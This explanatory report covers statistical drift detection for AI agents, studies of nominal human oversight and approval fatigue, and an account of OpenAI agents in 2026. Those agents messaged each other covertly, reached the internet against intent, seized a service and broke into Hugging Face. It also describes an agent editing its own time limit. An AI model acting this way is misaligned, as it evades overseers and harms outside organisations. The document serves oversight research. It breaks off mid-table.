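The emails that Knight's staff overlooked described the fault, so one careful reader could have raised the alarm. But drift doesn't show up in any single record. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one out of 1,000 runs this year and two out of 1,000 next year, where a run is one task from start to finish. Next year's harmful runs will look just like this year's, but they will be twice as common.

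A statistical test can reveal a slow change by adding up weak evidence from thousands of runs. Even for the best test, collecting enough runs may take minutes or years, depending mostly on how often the agent runs and how much its behavior has changed.

### Control charts

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart in the 1920s to monitor factory output. The chart plots a measurement over time, with a center line at its normal value and limits on either side. The limits are usually three standard deviations (the usual measure of chance variation) from the center. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

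Suppose the insurance team rechecks 1,000 of each month's 10,000 claims. At the original error rate of 1 percent, it should find about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of about three. The upper limit is between 19 and 20, so the team investigates if it finds 20 or more. If the error rate rose by 0.1 percentage points a month, it would reach that number after about seven months on average. With its monthly comparisons, the team missed the same drift for two years.

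A tighter limit would react sooner but raise more false alarms. A rise of half a percentage point over the first month's rate means 15 errors in a sample of this size, and a system that had not changed would reach 15 by chance about once a year. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to quality control, says that limits of three standard deviations give roughly one false alarm in 370 measurements if the chance variation follows a bell curve. That is about one every 31 years with monthly measurements, or four a day with one measurement a minute.

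The chart tests each point separately, so it misses evidence that builds up over several points. Five months in a row with 15 errors each would be very unusual for a system that normally makes 10 a month, but no single month would cross the limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a loss of information. It also notes that no method with the same rate of false alarms is more likely than the chart to catch a change at the moment it happens. The chart therefore works well for sudden, large failures but poorly for drift.

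### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method that keeps the earlier evidence. It is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The insurance team could apply it as follows:

1. Count the month's errors and subtract 12, which is halfway between the normal 10 and the 14 that the team wants to catch.
2. Add the result to a running score.
3. If the score is below zero, reset it to zero.
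4. If the score is 13 or more, raise an alarm.

Here is how the score might develop if the error rate jumped to about 1.5 percent in the fourth month:

| Month | Errors found | Errors minus 12 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 13 | 1 | 11 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 15 (alarm) |

No month came close to 20 errors, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. Without the reset, a long good period would leave a large negative score, which a later problem would have to cancel before it could raise an alarm.

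The team has to decide in advance what size of change to look for. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that subtracting the halfway value detects a change of that size fastest for a given rate of false alarms. Subtracting less suits smaller changes but is slow to detect big ones.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the method with random readings whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first 500. Single readings typically differ from the average by about 1, and the change is not visible in their plot. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it after 60 readings. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was lucky, because a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of a little over 200 readings and a false alarm about every 1,000.

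### Moving and fixed baselines

Both methods can miss drift if the baseline moves along with it, which is how the insurance team's monthly comparisons failed. A longer average helps only in part. Suppose the team uses the average of the previous six months. That average describes the system as it was three and a half months ago, so with a drift of 0.1 points a month, the current rate stays 0.35 points above it. The gap never grows, however long the drift continues. In general, for a baseline that averages the previous L months:

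gap = monthly drift × (L + 1) / 2

A 12-month average would leave a gap of 0.65 points and trigger the half-point rule, but it would miss a drift half as fast. An average of any length will miss drift that is slow enough.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem but eventually becomes outdated. If the insurer starts to cover motorcycles and those claims are harder to sort, the error rate might rise to 1.6 percent with no change in the system. The CUSUM would then raise an alarm every three or four months. The team could set a new baseline for the new mix of claims, but if it does this after every alarm without finding the cause, it is using a moving baseline that updates less often.

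Rerunning the current system on the first month's claims can help show whether the system or the claims have changed. If the system still gets 1 percent of them wrong, the claims have changed. This test works until the old claims no longer resemble the new ones, and by then the team needs a second set of reference claims, used alongside the first for a while.

### The shortest possible delay

Suppose each of an agent's runs is either harmful or harmless, and the company wants to use CUSUM to catch a rise in the share of harmful runs from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent. Each harmful run adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to the score, because harmful runs are twice as likely after the change. Each harmless run subtracts about 0.001, because harmless runs are slightly less likely after the change. Before the change, 1,000 runs contain one harmful run on average and lower the score by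 about 0.31, ignoring the resets. After the change, 1,000 runs contain two on average and raise the score by about 0.39.

How soon the alarm comes depends on the threshold, which depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. Let γ (gamma) be the average number of runs between false alarms when nothing has changed. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that a threshold of ln(γ) is enough to guarantee this spacing. For one false alarm per million runs on average, the threshold is 13.8.

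Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that CUSUM is about as fast as any method can be when false alarms are very rare. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out the result. Lorden judged each method by its average delay under the least favorable circumstances, and the best achievable value is about:

delay = ln(γ) / D

D is the average amount of evidence in one new observation. It is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it measures how different the new behavior is from the old. If the share of harmful runs goes from p₀ to p₁, then:

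D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The reasoning is easy to follow. A company that tolerates few false alarms must collect ln(γ) units of evidence before it raises one, each run supplies D units, and the division gives the number of runs. With γ at one million:

| Rise in harmful runs | D | Runs to detect | At 1,000 runs a day | At 100,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.000387 | 35,700 | 36 days | 8.6 hours |
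| 0.1% to 1% | 0.0141 | 980 | 1 day | 14 minutes |

False alarms would come every 1,000 days, or nearly three years, at the slower pace and every ten days at the faster one.

By the time of the alarm, the agent whose rate doubled would have had about 71 harmful runs, roughly 36 more than usual. The agent whose rate went up tenfold would have had only about ten. A company could probably tolerate 36 extra misfiled records but not 36 extra deleted databases. For harm that serious, it needs limits and monitors that work on single actions.

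The formula is exact only in the limit, as false alarms become extremely rare, and it overestimates the delay for the smaller change here. A CUSUM with its threshold at 13.8 would need about 35,000 runs, but it would raise a false alarm only about once in four billion runs, far less often than the company asked for. Lowering the threshold to about 5.5 would allow a false alarm about once in a million runs and cut the delay to about 12,000 runs, or 12 days at 1,000 runs a day. That is close to the minimum, because later work cited by Xie and colleagues proved that a slight variant of CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. The formula is still useful for a first estimate and for seeing what affects the delay.

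Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. The company with 100,000 runs a day might find one false alarm every ten days too many. Making them 100 times rarer would lengthen the estimated delay by only a third, from 8.6 hours to about 11. The size of the change being detected affects the delay far more. For small changes, D shrinks roughly with the square of the difference, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

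The formula's result is also a number of runs rather than days, so a fast agent is easier to test for drift than a slow one. An agent that does 20 jobs a day would need almost five years to produce 35,700 runs.

Delays can be very short when each observation provides a lot of evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same bound to the moment a language model starts making things up. It combines 33 measurements taken at every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each token then provides about 3.5 units of evidence, as much as 9,000 runs in the example of the doubled rate. The bound on the delay is 1.3 tokens, with a false alarm every 100 tokens, or every few sentences. This suggests that a company should measure more about each run than whether it ended in harm, such as how many permissions the agent asked for or how often a monitor objected. These measurements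 help only if they change along with the harm.

### Checking as often as one likes

Many teams use an ordinary significance test instead. They compare this week's average score with the baseline and raise an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. This is sound for a single test, but a team that runs 20 separate tests on an unchanged system has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A dashboard that repeats the test after every run will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

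An e-process avoids this problem. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes part of the money on each observation, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. In the doubled-rate example, each harmful run doubles the money and each harmless run shrinks it by about 0.1 percent. If the rate of harmful runs is still 0.1 percent, the gains and losses balance on average.

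The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 through fair bets is at most 5 percent, however long the game lasts. The tester can therefore check the balance after every run and raise an alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

CUSUM is closely related. Its score is the logarithm of the tester's money, except that the tester gets a fresh dollar whenever the balance falls below one. Because of these top-ups, a CUSUM always raises a false alarm eventually, and it guarantees only the average time between false alarms. But without top-ups, a simple e-process may react slowly to a late change. After 30 uneventful days at 1,000 runs a day, the tester in the example would typically have about a hundredth of a cent left. If the rate of harmful runs then doubled, it would take 24 days to win back the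 first dollar. A more careful tester would lose less by betting little while nothing seems wrong.

### Has the system changed, or its judge?

When one AI model, the judge, scores another's work, the judge may change too. An unannounced update to the judge could lower the scores even though the product was as good as before. A company that wrongly blamed the product might then undo a useful update, while wrongly blaming the judge for a drop in scores would leave a real fault in place.

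Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes using fixed reference items, called anchors, to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the product. The anchors are old answers that people score once, before monitoring starts. While the system is in use, the judge keeps rescoring randomly chosen anchors, and an e-process tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones has shifted. The product can't affect this gap because the anchors don't change, so a shift means the judge has changed.

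A second e-process monitors the scores of new answers for a fall in quality. If only this one raises an alarm, Li's method identifies the product as the cause. If the anchors also trigger an alarm, earlier or within a set number of items afterward, the method identifies the judge as the cause.

Li tested the method on two public collections that already had human ratings, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. For each condition, Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items, and in the streams with a change, the change came at item 300. Li also ran an ordinary z-test at the 5 percent level on the same anchor scores, repeating it after each new score. The z-test raised false alarms in 75 percent of the unchanged streams for chatbot answers and 67 percent of those for summaries. The e-process raised false alarms in 3 percent for each collection, well within its limit of 10 percent.

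The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, also kept false alarms low but missed most small changes. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the test detected the change in 8 percent of the chatbot streams and 40 percent of the summary streams. The e-process detected it in 97 and 83 percent, respectively, but was slow, with a typical delay of about 500 items.

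The main monitor looked only for falling scores, so the lenient judge was unlikely to mislead anyone into blaming the product. Li therefore also told the original judge to grade more strictly, which made the product look worse. The method correctly identified the judge as the problem in 110 of 120 chatbot streams and in all 120 summary streams. Half of these streams also contained a real fall in the product's quality. That answer counted as correct there too, because nobody can trust the main alarm until the judge is fixed. A company that gets this result therefore still has to check the product.

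The method also needs many anchors. The successful setup had 200, and the judge rescored one for every five new items. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, the main monitor often raised its alarm about 300 items before the anchor monitor did. In a test of this smaller setup with an artificially harsh judge, the method wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 48 of 60 chatbot streams.

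Li also found that when quality fell for only one topic, a test on the overall average never detected it, even when the better judge scored 30 percent of the items. Separate tests for each topic often did. Someone who monitors only an insurance system's overall average could likewise miss a decline in how it handles flood claims if its results on everything else stayed good.

All of Li's changes were sudden, so the experiments don't show how well the method detects gradual drift. The anchors' human scores also go out of date if the company's idea of a good answer changes, and people then have to score the anchors again.

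### Testing within a single run

The same mathematics can help a company decide whether to stop one run before it finishes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with an AI verifier that scores an agent's progress after every step. The paper shows that a natural rule, stopping the agent as soon as the verifier puts its chance of success below 1 percent, can end many runs that would have succeeded, even when the verifier's scores are accurate. Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 9,900 get a score of 0.5 percent and 100 get a score of 50 percent, and that both scores are accurate. About 50 runs in each group would succeed if allowed to finish. The rule stops all 9,900 runs in the first group, including about half of all the runs that would have succeeded.

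E-valuator instead compares the whole sequence of scores so far with those of earlier runs whose outcomes are known. It works in three steps:

1. From some of the earlier runs, it learns how much more common a given sequence is among failures than among successes. This ratio is the evidence against the run.
2. From the remaining earlier runs, it takes the successful ones and notes the highest ratio that each reached at any step.
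3. It sets the alarm threshold so high that only a chosen share of successful runs would ever cross it, with a margin for error.

The limit on false alarms holds no matter how many steps a run has or how often the company checks, because the second step uses the highest ratio in the entire run.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems and question answering. On one set of questions, with false alarms allowed in up to 40 percent of successful runs, E-valuator caught 78 percent of the failing runs and wrongly stopped 31 percent of the successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores instead caught 84 percent of the failing runs but stopped 60 percent of the successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping bad runs early kept 86 percent of the agent's original accuracy while using 84 percent of the computation.

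These false alarm rates may be acceptable for saving computation, since a company can restart a run that it stopped by mistake, but they would be far too high for halting important work. With the margin that Sadhuka and colleagues used, setting the threshold requires at least 116 successful earlier runs for a 5 percent limit on false alarms, and more than 10,000 for a 0.1 percent limit. The tasks also had answers that a computer could mark as right or wrong. The researchers suggest using the method to detect unsafe runs, but someone would first have to collect and label enough unsafe examples.

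E-valuator also depends on a fixed baseline. After an update to the agent or the verifier, the earlier runs may no longer show what a successful run looks like.

### When the assumptions fail

The classical theory assumes independent observations, known behavior before and after the change, and a single moment when the behavior switches. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* states the problem in these terms. The theory also assumes that the tester sees each observation as it happens. An agent in everyday use is likely to violate all of these assumptions.

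Harmful runs often share a cause, so they come in clusters. If one web page with hidden instructions misleads an agent 20 times in an afternoon, those 20 runs alone push the CUSUM score past 13.8. Somebody should look into the page, but the alarm doesn't mean that the agent has drifted. Clusters also reduce the evidence each run provides. If runs come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, the company needs ten times as many runs. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that the statistician Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's bound to many kinds of dependent data in 1998, but the company must still work out how its runs depend on one another.

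The baseline is rarely known exactly. If the true rate is 0.15 percent, there is about a 12 percent chance of seeing ten or fewer harmful runs in 10,000 trials and concluding that the rate is 0.1 percent or less. A CUSUM built on a baseline of 0.1 percent would then drift upward even if the true rate had not changed, because the score tends to rise whenever that rate is above 0.144 percent. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, points out that most research fixes the rate of false alarms for one given baseline. Mei instead fixed the acceptable delay first and then made false alarms as rare as possible.

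Real drift is also gradual. Engineers use CUSUM to detect gradual changes, and Maghsoodloo (2013) calls this its main purpose in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, but detection takes longer than for a sudden change. Suppose a system does 1,000 runs a day, and the rate of harmful runs starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.01 percentage points a month. The CUSUM score does not tend to rise until the fifth month, when the rate passes 0.144 percent, and the alarm typically comes in the seventh. If the rate had doubled overnight, the alarm would have come in about five weeks.

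The hardest assumption to meet is that somebody knows promptly which runs were harmful. If customers take two months to complain about a wrong decision, every alarm comes two months later. The 35,700 runs in the example must also have been checked, so a company that has people check 20 of its 1,000 daily runs at random would need almost five years to collect that many.

An AI monitor can check every run on the same day, but its mistakes make the change hard to detect. The monitor in the earlier example catches 95 percent of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. When harmful runs double from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the share of runs it flags rises only from 1.09 to 1.19 percent. By the same formula, the company would need about 350,000 runs to detect this, which would take nearly a year at 1,000 runs a day.

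The company can do much better by having a person check the roughly 11 runs a day that the monitor flags and count only those that were actually harmful. Detection would then take about 38 days and require roughly half as much human work as the random checks. The person would have to keep recognizing harmful runs among many false alarms, and the monitor would have to keep missing the same share of harmful runs. The company could use anchors to test the monitor, and add some to the person's daily pile to test the person too.

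## The view that human oversight of fast or long-running agents is often nominal

Most ways of overseeing an agent still need a person to read a monitor's alarms, decide which runs were harmful, or approve a payment that an automatic check has held. Skeptics doubt that these people oversee very much. They think companies give someone an approval button without the time, information, skill or authority to use it well, and then count the button as a safeguard.

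Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call such oversight "nominal". After studying a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks, they concluded that an overseer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to step in before a failure becomes serious. Designers concentrate on the last of these, for example by adding a pause button, but the button doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when to press it.

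People who check only an agent's finished work can miss a lot of what it did along the way. In 2024, Sakana AI tested an agent called the AI Scientist with a time limit on its experiments. When some experiments ran over, the agent tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiments faster. Passi and Singh add that a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because people relax when almost nothing goes wrong.

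### How overseeing an agent may weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents are hard to oversee and that overseeing them also wears down the abilities people need to do it.

The first part of the argument is that a person using an agent has to get a job done and guard against the agent's mistakes at the same time. To judge one of the agent's requests properly, the user must remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee what the requested action will affect. The agent also produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people took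 fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

The second part extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who hand their work to an agent and so get less practice at looking for evidence, questioning conclusions and noticing when something is odd. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers who report losing touch with their code, and early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. This is weak support for a claim about overseers, because writing an essay with AI is different from checking an agent. Much of the research they cite measures effects on people who use AI, and their position paper adds no experiment.

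They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' reactions. Suppose a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it. If the training counts that approval as a success, the next version of the agent will write more summaries that are easy to skim, and users will check even less. This could happen without anyone intending it, and it would be hard to notice because approval rates would steadily improve while the agent's behavior and the users' standards slipped together.

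Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk but don't cite an agent in which it has happened. Their closest evidence is that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises a related concern about tools that use a person's past approvals to decide what to permit next. Those approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than trust.

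### What users of coding agents do

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its requests, but this is weak evidence by itself that their oversight is nominal. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Users' settings are stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Of these rules, 5 percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed tools such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

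People give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of online notes on an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9 percent of the time compared with 5 percent for new users.

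This is some of the best evidence against the skeptics, because it suggests that experienced users stop checking every step but keep watching and step in when necessary. Part of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, since users who no longer get permission requests can object only by interrupting. The figures don't show how many interruptions prevented harm and how many corrected a misunderstanding. The typical stretch of work between a user's messages lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow, but the longest lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than people can usually stay vigilant. Calling oversight "nominal" may therefore be much more accurate for long runs than for everyday use.

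In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over several months. Each had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on the software site GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The reviewers approved 30.1 percent of the changes in the earlier part of their records and 36.8 percent in the later part. Between their first and last tenth of reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient toward everyone.

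Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had grown used to approving, because those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code had improved. Companies updated these agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code got better.

Some approvals fail simply because the request doesn't contain enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands, so even a rested expert couldn't judge it from the request alone.

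Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions with approval by an AI monitor. The comparison is suggestive at most, because it excludes unflagged sessions and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

### Tired or out of practice

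Approval fatigue and loss of skill both make a person worse at catching an agent's mistakes, but they need different remedies. Anthropic's paid testers got worse at refusing dangerous commands within a single session. That is too short a time to forget how to program, so the cause must be fatigue or habit, and a break or a change of task might help. But programmers who have lost their skill after two years of delegating need practice, because a week's vacation won't make them any better at spotting a bad change.

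The two remedies can also conflict. If a company has an AI monitor approve most of an agent's actions, its programmers avoid hundreds of tedious requests, but they also see less of what the agent does and may lose their familiarity with the work sooner.

The evidence on skill loss is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, people performed better while they had AI help but worse once it was removed, mainly if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found in a study of 211 people that those with an AI assistant did better on a later test without it. The gains were mostly among people who had used it to explain concepts.

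*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked AI for help did worse once the AI was gone, and those who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. However, participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for answers may already have differed from the others.

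These experiments are about learning a skill, whereas a new overseer usually has the skill already. Two studies of doctors are closer to that situation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes research by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the change, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after it, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared only these two periods, so a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

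Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before the period with AI and in 27.2 percent after it. They found no significant loss of skill, but the margin of error includes a drop to about 23 percent, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other. The doctors in both studies also kept doing the examinations themselves, so they gave up much less practice than an engineer who hands whole tasks to an agent.

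Approval fatigue is thus much better established than skill loss among overseers. A company that wants to know whether its staff are losing skill will have to test them without AI. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but learn very different amounts from it.

### Blame without control

In debates about autonomous weapons, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon can't fire without their approval, and "on the loop" if it can fire by itself but they are watching and can stop it. Similarly, a programmer who answers each of an agent's permission requests is in the loop, and one who turns the requests off is at best on the loop.

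In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that the phrase makes supervision sound more real than it is. They contrast such supervision with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defense officer who in 1983 correctly judged that his equipment was malfunctioning when it warned of a nuclear attack. Petrov knew the system's limits, had the power to challenge it and had 30 minutes to decide. The agent in the customer database would make 36,000 changes in that time. Leins and Kaspersen would rather ask whether to automate a task at all than rely on somebody watching it afterward.

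A supervisor who can't follow events can still take the blame for them. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was plainly inattentive, but people are known to be bad at the kind of monitoring Uber had assigned her.

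Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use software to assess risks to children. If they overrule the software and a child dies, people will say they ignored the data, but people will also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

Blaming the supervisor is unfair and can also make the system less safe, because a company that can blame an employee has less reason to fix the design. Citigroup's regulators instead fined the firm over its weak controls, even though a trader had clicked past hundreds of warnings.

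The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse its decisions. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Htin complains that such laws require an overseer to be present without ensuring that the overseer is able to oversee. This is a little harsh, since the Act does list the abilities an overseer needs. Mitchell and colleagues object, more persuasively, that the rules do little to address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

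The requirement doesn't apply yet, so nobody knows how strictly regulators will read it, but European data protection law gives some indication. That law restricts decisions made by a machine alone if they significantly affect somebody. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that regulators don't let companies avoid this rule with a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. By that standard, a company would struggle to defend a reviewer who caught about one dangerous command in seven, as Anthropic's testers did.

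### Redesigning the job, limiting numbers or withholding autonomy

People who think oversight is often nominal disagree about what to do. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign the work around the overseer. To reduce fatigue, they suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together, that software check whatever needs no judgment, and that reviewers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks. A company can have reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that they think for themselves. Reviewers should also regularly do the underlying job without AI to maintain their skills. The person who approves an agent's work shouldn't benefit from the approval or have to meet an output target.

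They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer finds them. A company can then test its reviewers for drift in the same way as its agents. Suppose a reviewer who used to miss 40 percent of planted errors starts to miss 60 percent, and the company accepts one false alarm per 1,000 planted errors. By the formula for the shortest detection delay, detecting the change would take about 85 planted errors, or two months at two per working day. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers may also dislike the extra effort, since early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that let them rely on AI.

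Htin would give companies a legal reason to make such changes. A company would be negligent if it put a person in the loop of a high-risk system without designing the job for human abilities, or if it trained its staff only for the times when the AI works.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, doubts that any design can preserve human oversight of large groups of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten at once and would outlaw large swarms. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics, and the Hugging Face intrusion grew out of a test of about 1,200. The agents in that test were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then broke in.

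Davenport doesn't explain how he arrived at ten. The number of agents is also a poor guide to the overseer's workload, because one agent making 20 changes a second is too fast to follow, while a person might be able to keep up with a thousand agents that each send one report a week. A limit on the number of agents makes more sense as protection against coordination between them, which a person who examines them one at a time could easily miss.

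A stricter answer is to withhold full autonomy. Mitchell and Ghosh had earlier argued, with two other researchers, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more modestly that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is.

But a company that withholds autonomy by adding approval requests will cause approval fatigue again. It would do better to remove the agent's ability to act, for example by letting it draft emails that only a person can send, or to leave the task to people. Both options have drawbacks, and Paul Cheek takes the opposite view in MIT Sloan's *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, arguing that companies lose ground to competitors when they keep people in the loop for decisions that AI makes more efficiently.

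### Setting policy and checking samples

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog essay, accepts the evidence on approval fatigue but rejects the conclusion that people can't oversee agents. It argues that people should decide what agents may touch and which actions always need a second check, and that machines should apply those decisions to each action. Brokers already work this way. The essay points out that users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its single requests, so they evidently pay more attention to plans.

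That comparison is encouraging, but users often reject a plan because they want something different, so their rejections don't show that they would notice a dangerous one. Approving a plan also helps only if something checks that the agent follows it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that every method companies were using to reduce interruptions either required more trust in the agent or depended on a correctly configured sandbox.

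People can also check a sample of the agent's work. If one of an agent's 1,000 daily runs is harmful and a person checks 20 a day at random, they will see a harmful run about once every 50 days. Sampling is useful for estimating how common the problem is, but it won't stop much harm, so automatic limits and monitors have to do that.

Skeptics can reply that people who set policy also need to understand the work, and lose that understanding in the same way. Automatic checks may also make people less careful. The blog essay itself describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, where an automated aid sometimes failed to give a warning. People who relied on the aid missed 41 percent of the problems, while people working without one missed 3 percent. A company that adds an automatic monitor therefore can't assume that a person will still catch the same share of mistakes.

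A year-long experiment could settle much of this. A company could give experienced reviewers a few plans or batches of changes each day, including some planted dangerous ones, with enough time and information to judge them. Half the reviewers would also keep doing the underlying work by hand. If most reviewers still caught the dangerous ones at the end of the year, that would favor redesign and the division of labor in which people set policy. If they missed most of them even under these conditions, that would greatly strengthen the case for withholding autonomy. If the reviewers who kept practicing did no better than the others, skill loss would matter less than Mitchell and colleagues fear.

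Companies could help sooner by publishing how often a person's review stops serious harm that automatic checks have let through.

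## Whether a warning leads to a stop in time

People who favor AI monitors or complete records tend to assume that the hard part is noticing a problem, and that someone will then stop the agent. Skeptics expect whoever gets the alarm to misread it, or to lack the time or authority to act. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Both companies published enough dates to show how long they took to detect the break-ins, decide what to do and stop them.

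### OpenAI's four warnings

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models. It intended many of the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent left the first message for other agents on May 12. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet. At about that time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden internet use and an agent taking part in the messaging, but the activity continued.

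On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and saw that the agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal software service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

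On July 11 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and kept extending their access until July 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement. Hugging Face made the breach public on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data.

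OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. On July 20 they found evidence linking the company's own agents to the breach, and OpenAI disclosed this on July 21.

The three delays look very different depending on when the clock starts:

| Delay | From the first message (May 12) | From the breach (July 11) |
|---|---|---|
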